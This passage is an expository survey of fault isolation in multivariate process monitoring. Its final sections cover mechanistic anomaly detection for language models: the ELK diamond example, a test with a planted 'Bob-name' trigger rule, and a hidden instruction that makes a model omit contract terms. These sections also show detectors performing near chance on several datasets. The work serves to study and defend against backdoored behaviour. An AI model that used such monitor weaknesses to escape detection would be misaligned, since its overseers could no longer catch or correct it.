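Van den Kerkhof and colleagues extended the analysis to two sensors that fail together and found that none of the three formulas guarantees a correct result. In the worked example, if sensor 2 reads 5 too high and sensor 3 reads 5 too low, the reading is (0, 5, −5). The two errors partly cancel in the weighted sum, which is 0.6, so SPE is 0.36, barely over its limit. Partial decomposition gives contributions of 0, 1.44 and −1.08, so the faulty sensor 3 ranks last, below sensor 1, which has no fault.

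Sensor 3's contribution is negative because its error offsets part of sensor 2's. Partly repairing sensor 3, so that its reading moved from −5 to −4, would raise SPE from 0.36 to 0.92. Ignoring the minus signs would rank these three sensors correctly, but it fails for the earlier reading of (2, −1.9, 3.09), where the tallest bar was positive but belonged to the wrong sensor. Complete decomposition again gives sensor 1 the tallest bar, and RBC again gives a three-way tie.

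When there are more residual directions, RBC can rank a correct variable above the faulty ones, which is worse than a tie. Suppose two of the tank's three thermometers read 5 too high and the third is correct, so the reading is (5, 5, 0). Resetting the correct thermometer to 5 would make all three agree and bring SPE from 16.7 to zero, so its RBC is 16.7. Each faulty thermometer has an RBC of only 4.2, so RBC wrongly identifies the correct thermometer as the faulty one.

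To measure how often this happens, Van den Kerkhof and colleagues simulated another process with six sensors and three hidden variables. They built the model from 2,000 normal samples and tried errors from 0.1 to 4, with 3,000 faulty samples for each size. When two sensors failed, both had errors of the same size and sign. The researchers examined every faulty sample, including those that would not have set off an alarm.

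When one sensor was faulty, RBC did best among the methods using SPE contributions. Both RBC and partial decomposition reached 100 percent for large errors, as the theory predicts, but complete decomposition did not match them. T² contributions were less reliable than SPE contributions.

With two faulty sensors, complete decomposition of SPE was correct at most 7 percent of the time, whatever the size of the error. Picking two of the six sensors at random would find the right pair once in 15 tries, or 6.7 percent of the time, so at its best the method did about as well as guessing. RBC, the best formula for one fault, did worse than partial decomposition. Van den Kerkhof and colleagues attribute this to partial decomposition's closer tie to the measurements, since it multiplies by the sensor's own reading. All three did worse overall than ranking the sensors by how far each was from its own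 average.

The result for two faults is a serious problem even in a plant where most faults involve one sensor, because neither the alarm nor the contribution plot shows an investigator how many sensors are at fault.

### The number of components can change the culprit

The weights α and γ are sums over the kept components, so they change whenever an engineer keeps more or fewer. In the worked example, the leading component alone explains about 91 percent of the normal variation, so an engineer who wanted 90 percent instead of 95 would keep only that one, leaving two residual directions. For the same reading of (0, 0, 5), complete decomposition would then give about 2.8, 2.6 and 11.6. The tallest bar would move from sensor 1 to sensor 3, although the sensors, the normal data and the fault are unchanged.

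Keeping fewer components does not always fix the problem. Van den Kerkhof and colleagues simulated a process driven by three hidden variables, so they knew that the right number of components was three. When one sensor was faulty, RBCs for SPE were less accurate with two or four components than with three. With two faulty sensors and partial decomposition of T², two components did about as well as three, and four did clearly worse. In a real plant nobody knows the right number, and the researchers observe that engineers choosing it rarely, if ever, consider how their choice affects the contribution plot.

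### Why control limits on the bars don't help

An engineer could instead ignore the ranking and check whether each bar is unusually tall for its own sensor. Westerhuis and colleagues introduced limits for this purpose, and they help when the bars are uneven even in a healthy plant. In the worked example, complete decomposition gives sensor 1 an average of 0.032 in normal operation and sensor 3 only 0.0065, so sensor 3's bar could easily be shorter than sensor 1's usual bar even when sensor 3 has a modest fault.

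The limits correct for that unevenness but not for smearing. For the three sensors, the 99 percent limits on the complete contributions are about 0.21, 0.08 and 0.04. The fault in sensor 3 produces bars of 2.07, 0.75 and 0.42, each about ten times its limit. Limits for RBC have the same problem. Alcala and Qin derived them from the covariance of the normal data, and in this case every sensor has a limit of 0.33 and an RBC of 3.24. Both sets of limits therefore flag all three sensors as abnormal, although only sensor 3 is faulty.

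The limits come from fault-free data, so they describe how large a sensor's contribution gets when every sensor reads correctly. During a fault, a healthy sensor's contribution includes part of the faulty reading, which can be enough to push it over its limit. Alcala and Qin concluded that their own limits cannot identify the cause of a fault, and that investigators can rely only on the relative size of the contributions. Ranking contributions by size is reliable for one large fault and uncertain otherwise. The limits can also fail to flag any sensor, since several slightly raised contributions can push the score over its limit while each stays below its own.

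Software still uses limits in this way. Capezza, Centofanti and colleagues (2022) describe *funcharts*, a package for monitoring whole curves of measurements, and demonstrate it on a ferry's carbon dioxide emissions. After an alarm, the engineer investigates the variables whose contributions exceed their own upper limits. This is a reasonable list of places to look, but when variables are strongly correlated, many of those on the list may be healthy.

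The Shapley value, from game theory, is a more elaborate way of dividing the score, but it has the same weakness. A sensor's Shapley value is the average amount it raises the score when the sensors are added one at a time, in every possible order. In *On Using the Shapley Value for Anomaly Localization*, Blum, Fang and Freytag (2025) scored each group of sensors by how improbable its readings would be in normal operation, then tested each sensor's Shapley value against a threshold chosen to minimise errors. They proved that, for independent sensors, this test gives the same decisions as a much simpler test of each sensor by itself.

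The results were different for correlated sensors. In some cases with two sensors, of which only the second was anomalous, the Shapley test also declared the first one anomalous, with a probability that approached 1 as the anomaly grew. Suppose the two sensors have a correlation of 0.9, the first reads its average, and the second is *a* standard deviations away from its own. Leaving out constants, the healthy sensor's share is about 1.07*a*² and the faulty one's is about 1.57*a*². A ranking would be correct, but the healthy sensor's share also grows without bound, so a large enough anomaly will push it over any fixed threshold. A larger fault therefore makes a test with separate thresholds worse, even though it helps RBC rank sensors correctly.

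### Can a classifier learn to read smeared plots?

Smearing might do little harm if every fault smeared in its own way. A plant with records of past faults could then train a classifier to recognise the whole pattern of bars, much as Kodak proposed to do with the library in its patent. In 2015, Wuyts, Gins and colleagues tested this in *Fault Identification in Batch Processes Using Process Data or Contribution Plots*, using a simulated penicillin fermentation with 12 measurements and six types of fault. They trained some classifiers on contributions and others on the measurements, and compared how often each identified the right fault.

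Wuyts and colleagues report detailed results for complete decomposition of SPE and a classifier that assigns each new fault to the type of its nearest training example, with six training batches per type. The classifier was correct 76.4 percent of the time using the contributions at the time of the alarm, and 88.0 percent using the measurements, scaled by their normal average and spread. Smearing does not account for the whole gap, because squaring a residual also discards its sign. When they removed the signs from the measurements, accuracy fell to 84.9 percent, which suggests that the lost signs account for only a few of the 11.6 points.

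The classifier improved when it also received data from the ten time steps that followed, reaching 98.4 percent with the measurements and 91.4 percent with the contributions. The contributions outperformed only completely unscaled measurements, which gave 51.3 percent because normal values in a fermentation change from hour to hour. Wuyts and colleagues concluded that smearing reduces accuracy and that a classifier for this process should use the measurements.

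## What reduces smearing, and at what cost?

Smearing comes from the weights γᵢⱼ, which carry sensor j's reading into sensor i's bar. An engineer can set all these weights to zero by using every sensor together to raise the alarm, then ranking the sensors by how far each reading is from that sensor's average. Van den Kerkhof and colleagues recommend this approach, called univariate isolation, whenever the principal components have no clear physical meaning. It eliminates smearing but discards the correlations between sensors, and some faults are visible only in those correlations. Other remedies keep the correlations but require, for example, an assumption about the number of faults or a map of causes.

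### Ranking each sensor by its own deviation

In the previous section, partial decomposition of the reading (2, −1.9, 3.09) assigned the largest contribution to sensor 1, which was healthy. Univariate isolation correctly identifies sensor 3, whose reading is farthest from its average.

Fuentes-García, Maciá-Fernández and Camacho (2017), in *Evaluation of Diagnosis Methods in PCA-based Multivariate Statistical Process Control*, compared contribution plots and RBC with univariate isolation, which scores each variable by x|x|, its squared deviation with the original sign. They planted the anomalies themselves so that they would know which variables were responsible. They simulated 100 observations of 10, 100 or 1,000 variables, picked one to three variables in a normal observation, and moved those away from their averages until SPE or T² reached twice its limit. Then they divided the average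 contribution of the altered variables by that of the unaltered ones, ignoring signs. A ratio of 1 means that a method does not distinguish the two groups.

Univariate isolation had the highest ratio in most cases, and its lead mattered most for T². The exception was SPE with 100 variables and 100 observations, where contribution plots and RBC did better. Results were similar in a simulated yeast fermentation. On traffic data from a communications network, the differences between the univariate method, contribution plots and RBC were too small to matter in practice.

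RBC had very low ratios for T², and with one component its ratio was always exactly 1. In that case M = ppᵀ/λ, where p is the component's direction and λ its variance, so that

RBCᵢ = (pᵢt/λ)² / (pᵢ²/λ) = t²/λ

The loading pᵢ cancels, and every variable's contribution equals T² itself.

The test probably favours univariate isolation, because it pushes every altered variable away from its own average, which is what the univariate score measures. The ratio can also be high even when a healthy variable has the tallest bar, because it compares averages. If one altered variable has a bar of 10 and 999 healthy ones average 0.1, the ratio is 100, even if one of the healthy bars is 20.

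In Van den Kerkhof and colleagues' simulation, univariate isolation lost its advantage when the error was small and confined to a single sensor. RBC and partial decomposition of SPE identified the faulty sensor more often in those cases. A small error is hard to distinguish from a sensor's ordinary variation, but it can stand out when the reading is compared with the value predicted from the other sensors.

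### Faults that show only in a relation

Suppose the liquid in the tank is hotter than usual, so that all three thermometers should read 2 standard deviations above average, but thermometer 1 is stuck at its average. The reading is (0, 2, 2). No thermometer is more than two standard deviations from its average, but the three normally agree so closely that the squared Mahalanobis distance d² is 28.6, which exceeds the 99 percent limit of 11.3. Univariate isolation ranks the stuck thermometer last because its deviation is zero.

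RBC ranks thermometer 1 first. The distance d² has the same form as the other scores, xᵀMx, with M = S⁻¹. Its RBCs for the three thermometers are 24.4, 7.5 and 7.5. Resetting thermometer 1 to match the others removes most of the anomaly.

Fuentes-García and colleagues defend the univariate method by arguing that an anomaly may break the normal correlations, which makes a model built on them a poor guide to the cause. For the stuck thermometer, though, the broken correlation is the only evidence of the fault. Their planted anomalies include no case like this, so their results don't show how often univariate isolation would miss one. That rate depends on the plant, because the method easily finds a sensor that suddenly reads far too high but may miss a stuck one, whose readings can look normal.

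### Resetting several sensors together

RBC resets one sensor at a time, which is why it can fail when two are faulty. An engineer can instead reset a whole set of sensors jointly. If the columns of a matrix E are the directions ξᵢ of the sensors in the set, the corrections that lower the score the most are

f = (EᵀME)⁻¹EᵀMx

and the score falls by fᵀEᵀMx. With one sensor in the set, this is the RBC formula. The engineer then looks for the smallest set that brings the score back under its limit.

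This can solve the case in which two thermometers read 5 too high and the third is correct. With SPE, resetting the correct thermometer brought the score to zero. With d², the same reset leaves a score of 26.3, well over the limit, because three matching readings that high are also abnormal. Resetting either faulty thermometer alone isn't enough either, and the only pair of resets that works is the faulty pair.

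The engineer has to try every pair to find this. A quicker search, which repeatedly resets the sensor with the largest RBC, starts with the working thermometer and ends up resetting all three. Even a full search relies on the assumption that one fault is more likely than two. If the errors are 3 instead of 5, resetting the working thermometer alone brings d² down to 9.5, and the search stops there. The engineer can't tell from the reading (3, 3, 0) alone whether two thermometers are faulty or the tank is hot and one thermometer is stuck.

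*Multivariate outlier explanations using Shapley values and Mahalanobis distances* (Mayrhofer and Filzmoser, 2022) gives an example in which two procedures pick entirely different variables. Five variables, each pair correlated at 0.9, have the values (0, 1, 2, 2.2, 2.5). The score d² is 44.9, above the limit of 15.1. A procedure that moves suspicious variables towards their averages picks variables 3, 4 and 5. Another, which moves them towards the values predicted from the other variables, picks 1 and 2. Jointly resetting either set brings d² below 7, so the anomaly could be three readings that are too high or two that are too low.

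They also compared the two procedures on simulated data with 5 to 40 variables. In one test, some of the variables were strongly correlated, and the altered values broke the normal relations between variables without being extreme individually. Of the values flagged by the procedure that uses predictions, 92 percent had been altered, compared with 55 percent for the one that uses averages. Both found only about 55 percent of the altered values. When the researchers instead shifted values of weakly correlated variables upwards, the procedure that uses averages did better on both measures, because such variables are of little use for predicting each other.

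Searching every set soon becomes impractical. A thousand sensors form 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples, and the 16,384 features of a sparse autoencoder form 134 million pairs. A cheaper method allows a correction to every sensor but adds a penalty for each, much as the training of a sparse autoencoder does for active features. It looks for the corrections that minimise

(x − f)ᵀM(x − f) + λ(|f₁| + |f₂| + …)

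A computer can solve this without trying every set, and a large enough λ makes many of the corrections exactly zero.

The result depends on λ, however. For the reading (5, 5, 0), setting λ to 1 gives corrections of 4.5, 4.5 and −0.4, which is nearly right. Setting it to 6 gives 2, 2 and −2.4, so the correct thermometer has the largest correction. Both settings bring d² under its limit, so the engineer can't use the limit to choose between them.

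### Shapley values depend on how absent sensors are filled in

The Shapley value adds sensors to a group one at a time, so somebody has to decide what an absent sensor reads. Mayrhofer and Filzmoser set it to its average. If x holds the deviations from average, then adding sensor k to a group A raises the score by

mₖₖxₖ² + 2xₖ(the sum of mₖⱼxⱼ over every sensor j in A)

Over all possible orders, any other sensor j joins before sensor k exactly half the time. The average therefore halves the second term, which cancels the 2, and extends the sum to every other sensor:

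φₖ = mₖₖxₖ² + xₖ(the sum of mₖⱼxⱼ over every other sensor j) = xₖ(Mx)ₖ

This is partial decomposition. Mayrhofer and Filzmoser proved it for d², and the same steps work for SPE and T². The formula also makes Shapley values faster to compute, because it avoids scoring every possible group. *Explainable Outlier Detection for Multivariate Functional Data* (2026) uses the formula for measurements that are whole curves.

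Much of the appeal of Shapley values is that no other division satisfies the same set of fairness conditions. For example, the shares must add up to the score, and two sensors that have the same effect on every group must get equal shares. Partial decomposition meets these conditions, but it still gave the tallest bar to a healthy sensor for the reading (2, −1.9, 3.09). The conditions apply only after somebody has chosen how to fill in absent sensors, and they do not determine which choice is right.

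Takeishi and Kawahara (2020), in *On Anomaly Interpretation via Shapley Values*, made a different choice. They set absent variables to nearby values that make the anomaly score as low as possible. If the values can be any distance away, and normal readings follow a normal distribution, this gives the same division as the Shapley values that Blum and colleagues studied, apart from a constant factor. For the stuck thermometer, the methods compare as follows:

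| Method applied to (0, 2, 2) | Thermometer 1 (stuck) | Thermometer 2 | Thermometer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared deviation from average | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| RBC of d² | 24.4 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Shapley, absent sensors at their averages | 0 | 14.3 | 14.3 |
| Shapley, absent sensors at the lowest-scoring values | 13.8 | 7.4 | 7.4 |

Both Shapley rows add up to 28.6 and satisfy the fairness conditions, but they identify different thermometers. Filling in averages gives a share of zero to any sensor that reads its average, which is right for a healthy sensor but wrong for a stuck one. Filling in the lowest-scoring values finds the stuck sensor but brings back smearing, as Blum and colleagues showed with a healthy sensor whose share kept growing.

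Mayrhofer and Filzmoser also divide the score among pairs of variables, which can directly reveal a broken relation. For the two numbers in the opening section that normally rise together but read (2, −2), about 95 percent of the d² of 80 belongs to the pair rather than to either number alone. In a dataset of cars, the pair scores for the Pagani Huayra pointed to its price and weight, because at 1,350 kilograms it is unexpectedly light for such an expensive sports car. But if the pair scores measure deviations from the average, they can't identify the stuck thermometer, because every term involving it contains a zero.

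Experiments suggest that filling in absent variables from the ones present helps reduce smearing. Takeishi (2019), in *Shapley Values of Reconstruction Errors of PCA for Explaining Anomaly Detection*, averaged over the values predicted from the variables present. The data described cars by 11 variables, and each of 957 trials set one variable of one car to that variable's highest value in the test set. The altered variable had the largest Shapley value in 48.4 percent of trials and the largest squared residual, or complete decomposition of SPE, in 31.6 percent. With the lowest value instead, the figures were 48.4 and 27.1 percent. Shapley values did better, but they still ranked the wrong variable first in more than half the trials, even though only one variable had changed.

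Takeishi and Kawahara compared their Shapley values with univariate isolation and other methods. They added noise of one to two standard deviations to one variable (or flipped its value, in a dataset with only yes-or-no variables) and measured that variable's mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if it always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. With a detector that models the probability of normal data, the Shapley method did clearly better than univariate isolation on four of six datasets, about the same on one, and worse on the other. On a dataset with 166 variables, the Shapley method scored 0.95 and univariate isolation 0.06, while on a dataset of computer intrusions with 10 variables, the Shapley method scored 0.56 and univariate isolation 0.87.

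These results seem to contradict those of Fuentes-García and colleagues, but the anomalies were different. Noise of one or two standard deviations can leave a variable close to its average, or even move it closer. Fuentes-García and colleagues always pushed variables away from their averages until the alarm score was twice its limit. Univariate isolation seems safer for large outward errors, but poor for small errors among strongly correlated variables.

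The calculation also takes more compute than partial decomposition because it has to find a lowest-scoring value separately for each variable. Takeishi and Kawahara describe it as practical for about 100 to 500 variables and leave open how to handle larger problems.

### Dividing the alarm among components

An engineer can also avoid smearing between sensors by dividing the alarm among components instead. T² is a sum with one term per component, t²/λ, and contains no products of different components. Complete decomposition, partial decomposition and RBC all give the same result for components, so the engineer doesn't have to choose between them.

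This helps only if the components are interpretable. Van den Kerkhof and colleagues recommend it when engineers can link each component to a physical process, because the result is then a group of sensors from that process. In the tank, the leading component represents the overall temperature of the liquid. If all three thermometers read 3, T² is 9.6, which is over its limit of 6.6. "The liquid is too hot" is then a more useful explanation than three equal bars.

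The tank's other two components have no such meaning. They have the same variance, so any two perpendicular directions in the residual subspace would serve equally well. Van den Kerkhof and colleagues say that the components of process data seldom all have a clear physical interpretation. Components also describe a single faulty sensor poorly, because its error appears in every component in which that sensor has a loading.

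### Using the order of events

A fault often spreads, so the sensor that first departed from normal may be closer to the cause than the one with the largest contribution now. Zhu and Braatz's two-dimensional contribution map shows each variable's contribution over time, so an engineer can see the order in which the variables became abnormal. If the flow of cooling water drops and several temperatures rise a few minutes later, the order suggests that the problem began with the water flow, even if the temperatures end up with larger contributions.

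The order in which sensors cross their limits can mislead when they respond at different speeds. A slow sensor near the fault may cross its limit after a fast one farther away. If the plant records readings every five minutes and the fault spreads in one minute, all the affected sensors may appear to change at once.

Accumulating rankings over time can also help average out their errors. Cartocci, Costante and colleagues (2020), in *PCA Methods and Evidence Based Filtering for Robust Aircraft Sensor Fault Diagnosis*, kept a running total for each of 18 sensors on a light aircraft. Every tenth of a second, they added 0.01 to the total of the sensor with the largest contribution and subtracted 0.005 from the others, stopping at zero. They declared a sensor faulty when its total reached 0.2, which takes at least two seconds. They report that this filter was particularly effective at reducing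 false alarms.

A filter like this removes only brief mistakes. With these numbers, any sensor that has the tallest bar more than a third of the time will tend to climb towards the threshold. If smearing gives a healthy sensor the tallest bar at every moment, waiting longer makes the wrong answer look more certain. This happens with complete decomposition for some faults, whatever their size.

### Using a map of causes

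Takeishi and Kawahara think rigorous localisation requires a physical or causal model of the system. Such a model shows which variables influence which, so an engineer can check whether each variable behaves as expected given its causes. *Causal structure based root cause analysis of outliers* (Janzing, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2019) scores each variable this way, then uses Shapley values to divide a target variable's anomaly among the variables upstream of it.

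Suppose a reactor's temperature follows the temperature of its cooling water, with a correlation of 0.9. The water reads 3 standard deviations too high and the reactor 2.9, so univariate isolation rates them almost equally abnormal. But given the water's temperature, the expected reactor reading is 2.7, with a standard deviation of 0.44, so the reactor is behaving normally and only the water needs explaining. If the reactor reads 0 instead, its own deviation is zero, but it is more than six conditional standard deviations below the value expected from the water's temperature. The map therefore removes the smearing and still detects the broken relation.

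If the map's arrow points the wrong way, so that the reactor heats the water, the first reading makes the reactor look abnormal and the water look like its normal consequence. The correlation is 0.9 either way, so normal data on these two variables alone would not reveal the mistake.

*Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies* (Suhr, Kaltenpoth and Vreeken, 2026) also uses a map to distinguish a misread sensor from a real change in the process. If the reactor's thermometer reads unusually low but the pressure, which depends on the reactor's temperature, hasn't fallen, the thermometer is probably wrong. If the pressure has fallen too, the reactor has probably cooled. The paper's model can't tell the two cases apart for a variable that influences nothing else on the map. It also assumes that no unmeasured cause affects two of the variables, so it doesn't apply to the tank,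 where the liquid's true temperature affects all three thermometers.

*Root Cause Explanation of Outliers under Noisy Mechanisms* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2023) attributes anomalies to the connections on the map as well as to the variables. For example, if dirty pipes stop cooling water from cooling a reactor, the fault is in the connection between the water and the reactor.

Without a map, even a perfect measurement of each variable's deviation can point to the wrong cause. *Graph-Free Root Cause Analysis* (Pham, 2026) gives the example of an online service that calls another service *k* times in a row for each request. If every call is slightly slow, the delays add up, and even after allowing for ordinary variation, the caller can look √*k* times as abnormal as the service that caused them, or five times as abnormal with 25 calls. This is probably compatible with the conclusion in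 *Toward Universal Laws of Outlier Propagation* (2025) that weak outliers cannot produce strong ones, because 25 slow calls in a row are together as improbable as the one long delay. A monitor that scores each call separately underestimates how abnormal the slow service is.

Pham avoids needing a full map by separating each component's internal measurements, such as processor use, from external ones that other components can observe, such as response time. A component that is abnormal in both is more likely to be the cause than one that is only slow. On 735 failures deliberately caused in three online systems, the method ranked the right component first 68 percent of the time on average, a relative improvement of 21 percent over the best of 12 other methods. It assumes that faults don't spread into other components' internal measurements, which was false in about a third of the cases.

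Engineers who know a plant well can draw its causal map by hand, as Chiang and Braatz do, but learning one from data is much harder. According to an earlier evaluation cited by Pham, 21 methods that use causal inference to find root causes fall short, largely because the methods for discovering the causal connections are unreliable.

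## How well can monitors detect anomalous activations?

Tracing an alarm to a feature is useful only if the alarm was correct. In Alcala and Qin's simulated plant, squared prediction error (SPE) detected 78 percent of single-sensor faults. Detectors that monitor a language model's activations are far less consistent. The same detector can be perfect on arithmetic questions but no better than chance on questions about cities.

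### Unusual inputs and unusual reasons

In the imagined law firm example, the Portuguese text and the hidden instruction both moved the activation away from the trusted set, so distance alone can't distinguish them. In 2022 Paul Christiano proposed a better target in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation he founded. ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows.

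Christiano imagines a diamond in a vault and a model that predicts what the vault's cameras will show. In every trusted example, the diamond appears on camera because it is there. On a new input, the model again predicts that the diamond will appear, but this could be because it is still in the vault or because a robber has replaced it with a fake. A mechanistic anomaly detector should raise an alarm when the normal reason for the prediction no longer applies, even if the predicted picture is the same.

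Detecting anomalous activations differs from detecting unusual inputs, because a model can process an unusual input in the usual way or an ordinary-looking one in an unusual way. If a model summarises a Portuguese contract fully and correctly, only the input is unusual, and the monitor should not raise an alarm. It should raise one if the model omits the penalty terms because of an instruction in clause 14, since the processing is then unusual too.

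Christiano also sketched a test that assumes researchers can list every reason the diamond appears safe and how often each one applies in the trusted set. They choose a small number ε that is larger than the total share of bad reasons, such as tampering. Any group of reasons that covers at least 1 − ε of the trusted cases might be the complete list of good ones. A new prediction passes only if every such group accounts for it.

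For example, suppose nobody tries to steal the diamond in 60 percent of trusted cases, a guard stops the thief in 39.9 percent, and a robber tampers with the cameras in 0.1 percent. With ε at 1 percent, every qualifying group must include both harmless reasons, so a prediction that relies on the guard passes. A prediction that relies on tampering fails, because the two harmless reasons qualify without tampering. But if guards had stopped thieves in only 0.5 percent of cases and nobody had tried in 99.4 percent, "nobody tried" would qualify by itself, and a successful defence would raise the same alarm as tampering. Christiano recognised that a new and good solution can look as suspicious as a theft.

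An alarm from this test would come with an explanation, namely the reason that was missing from the normal list. But nobody can yet draw up such a list for a large network, and Christiano acknowledged that ARC had no adequate definition of an explanation. *Heuristic Arguments*, a later talk on ARC's approach, describes the hope of finding features that causally explain why a model performs well and looking for outliers among those. Plain outlier detection, by contrast, treats all directions in activation space as equally important, although some affect the model's behaviour much more than others.

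For now, researchers mostly use an activation's distance from a trusted set as a proxy for whether the model produced its output for an unusual reason. They test their detectors on models in which they have planted a second mechanism, as Christiano recommended, so that they know which outputs the detectors should flag.

### The Alice and Bob test

Johnston and colleagues planted a faulty rule that their models follow when the prompt contains a "Bob-like" name. An earlier version of the test, from 2023, used only the names Alice and Bob, and a simple detector reached an average AUROC of 0.95. EleutherAI, the research group that ran both tests, later pointed out that a detector could get a perfect score on this version just by noticing which name was in the prompt.

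Johnston and colleagues used 16 Alice-like names and 16 Bob-like names. Four of the Alice-like names appear in the trusted set, and the test uses the other twelve, along with twelve Bob-like names. The trusted questions come from the easiest quarter of each dataset and the test questions from the hardest quarter. A good detector has to accept hard questions with unfamiliar Alice-like names and flag those with Bob-like names, without having seen any examples of Bob's behaviour.

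Five of the datasets cover arithmetic: addition, subtraction, multiplication, squaring and modular addition, which keeps only the remainder after division by a fixed number. The other five cover city populations, the hemispheres cities lie in, science, the sentiment of a text, and whether one sentence follows from another. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B separately on each dataset.

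Bob's rule sometimes gives the right answer, so the test includes questions on which Alice and Bob agree. On those, a Mahalanobis detector had an average AUROC of 0.750 with Llama, compared with 0.712 on questions where they disagree. The detector can therefore distinguish anomalous prompts even when Bob's rule gives the right answer. However, it may be responding to the kind of name rather than the faulty rule, because every anomalous prompt contains a Bob-like name.

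### What the detectors measure

The simplest detectors work directly on activations. One measures the Mahalanobis distance between a new activation and the average trusted activation. Another, the local outlier factor, compares the density of trusted activations around the new activation with the density around its nearest neighbours. It suits trusted sets that form several clusters, because a single average describes them poorly.

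Other detectors look at what influenced the answer. An attention head is a component that moves information between tokens, and each layer contains many of them. Attribution patching estimates each head's effect on the model's preference for "Yes" over "No":

effect of head h ≈ gₕ · (āₕ − aₕ)

Here aₕ is the head's activation, āₕ is its average, and gₕ is the gradient, which measures how quickly the preference changes with each number in aₕ. This gives a list of effects for each layer, one per head. Johnston and colleagues computed distances between these lists instead of between activations, so an input is anomalous if an unusual combination of heads seems to have determined the answer. In a variant called probe shift, they trained a simple classifier to predict the model's answer from a middle layer and estimated how much changes in earlier layers would change its prediction.

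A normalising flow is a network that learns to transform activations reversibly so that they follow a simple, known distribution. An activation counts as anomalous if it is improbable under that distribution. The researchers also tried computing the Mahalanobis distance after the transformation.

They tested two scores based on sparse autoencoder (SAE) features. One is a Mahalanobis distance that ignores correlations:

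(z₁ − m₁)²/s₁² + (z₂ − m₂)²/s₂² + …

where zⱼ is the strength of feature j, and mⱼ and sⱼ are its average and standard deviation in the trusted set. The other is a count of the features that are active on the new input but were never active in the trusted set.

The detectors had the following average AUROCs. The last column lists what an investigator could learn from each one besides the score:

| Detector | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Possible leads |
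|---|---|---|---|
| Activations, Mahalanobis | 0.816 | 0.741 | Layers and unnamed directions |
| Activations, local outlier factor | 0.846 | 0.762 | The most similar trusted examples |
| Attribution, Mahalanobis | 0.827 | 0.639 | Heads with unusual influence |
| Attribution, local outlier factor | 0.850 | 0.730 | Trusted examples with similar influences |
| Probe shift, local outlier factor | 0.852 | 0.737 | The same, for the middle-layer classifier |
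| Normalising flow, probability | not tested | 0.581 | Little, since its coordinates have no names |
| Normalising flow, Mahalanobis | not tested | 0.737 | Little, for the same reason |
| SAE, correlations ignored | not tested | 0.729 | Features outside their usual range |
| SAE, count of new features | not tested | 0.737 | A list of features new to the model's trusted record |

The count of new features is the crudest of these scores, but only two detectors did better on Llama. It is also the easiest to explain, because a count of 12 comes from 12 particular features whose labels an investigator can read.

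That list can miss relevant features and include irrelevant ones. The researchers used autoencoders trained on the original Llama, before fine-tuning, so the dictionary may contain no feature for following Bob's rule. Harder questions and unfamiliar names can also activate new features when nothing is wrong. A feature that was active even once in the trusted set never counts as new, however strongly it activates later. If one of the law firm's 200,000 trusted contracts had contained an instruction to an AI, this detector would leave the instruction feature off the list.

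### Perfect on arithmetic and near chance elsewhere

The averages hide a sharp division between tasks. For Llama, combining the scores from all the monitored layers gave these AUROCs:

| Dataset | Mahalanobis | Count of new SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Subtraction | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Multiplication | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Squaring | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Modular addition | 0.964 | 0.986 |
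| Sentiment | 0.541 | 0.454 |
| Sentence inference | 0.532 | 0.496 |
| Hemisphere | 0.517 | 0.501 |
| Population | 0.491 | 0.481 |
| Science | 0.365 | 0.455 |

None of the ten datasets therefore has a score close to the average of 0.741, and an operator would be wrong to read that average as "fairly good" performance on any of them.

Some of the failures came from the model or the data rather than the detectors. On the hemisphere, science and sentence inference datasets, Llama had not learned to treat the two kinds of names differently on hard questions, so there was no anomalous behaviour to find. Without those three datasets, the Mahalanobis average rises to 0.857. In the science data, the correct answer was also "true" for more than 99 percent of the easy questions and "false" for more than 99 percent of the hard ones, which could easily make normal answers look anomalous.

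Llama's behaviour doesn't explain why the detectors failed on the population and sentiment datasets. Llama did learn to answer differently for Bob-like names, but the detectors still did about as well as guessing. The population data had a similar shift in its answers, but the local outlier factor reached 0.987 on Mistral, which was trained on the same data.

EleutherAI found that one quantity predicted the Mahalanobis detector's success well. It is the squared distance between the average Alice activation and the average Bob activation, divided by the total variance of the activations:

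S = ‖μ_Alice − μ_Bob‖² / (total variance)

No detector did well when S was below 0.01, meaning the gap between the two averages was less than a tenth of the overall spread. Few did badly when S was above 0.1. S was lower for Llama than for Mistral. Calculating S requires labelled examples of both kinds of behaviour, so an operator watching for an unknown anomaly can't use it to predict whether the monitor will work.

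Llama was the more capable of the two models and the harder to monitor, but two models are too few to establish a trend. EleutherAI called the results discouraging and gave the work a lower priority. The results suggest that a model can develop anomalous behaviour of practical importance that these methods don't reliably detect.

### Do different detectors find the same anomalies?

Johnston and colleagues also compared the AUROCs of pairs of detectors across datasets and layers. The Mahalanobis detector's AUROCs had a correlation of 0.99 with the SAE count's and 0.97 with the local outlier factor's. They concluded that most activation-based detectors draw the same distinctions.

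An investigator can therefore switch from raw activations to named features and lose almost no accuracy. But the correlation is between results on whole datasets. Two detectors that both score about 1 on arithmetic and about 0.5 on everything else will have a very high correlation even if they flag different individual questions as anomalous. So the features that produce a high count on an input may not be the reason for its high Mahalanobis distance.

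Detectors based on attribution patching were less similar, with a correlation of 0.60. They did worse overall but sometimes worked where the others failed. On sentence inference with Mistral, the local outlier factor had an AUROC of 0.957 using the effects of attention heads and 0.513 using activations. Bob's rule seems to have changed which heads determined the answer without moving the activations far from normal. Simply combining the two kinds of data did not improve average performance, perhaps because the weaker signal on each dataset diluted the stronger one.

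An operator who can wait may do better by examining many live inputs together. Johnston and colleagues rescaled the test activations using the transformation that gives the trusted data equal variance in every direction, then looked for directions in which the test data varied much more than the trusted data. A score based partly on the strongest such direction had an average AUROC of 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama. The method also finds a direction that many anomalies share, which an investigator could compare with the directions of known features. However, it depends on the anomaly recurring. Every anomaly in this test came from the same rule, whereas the contract with the hidden instruction might be the only one of its kind.

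### Can trusted examples account for the output?

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, change the model's parameters (the numbers it learned in training) instead of examining its activations. If two outputs depend on the same internal mechanism, a small parameter change that damages one should usually damage the other.

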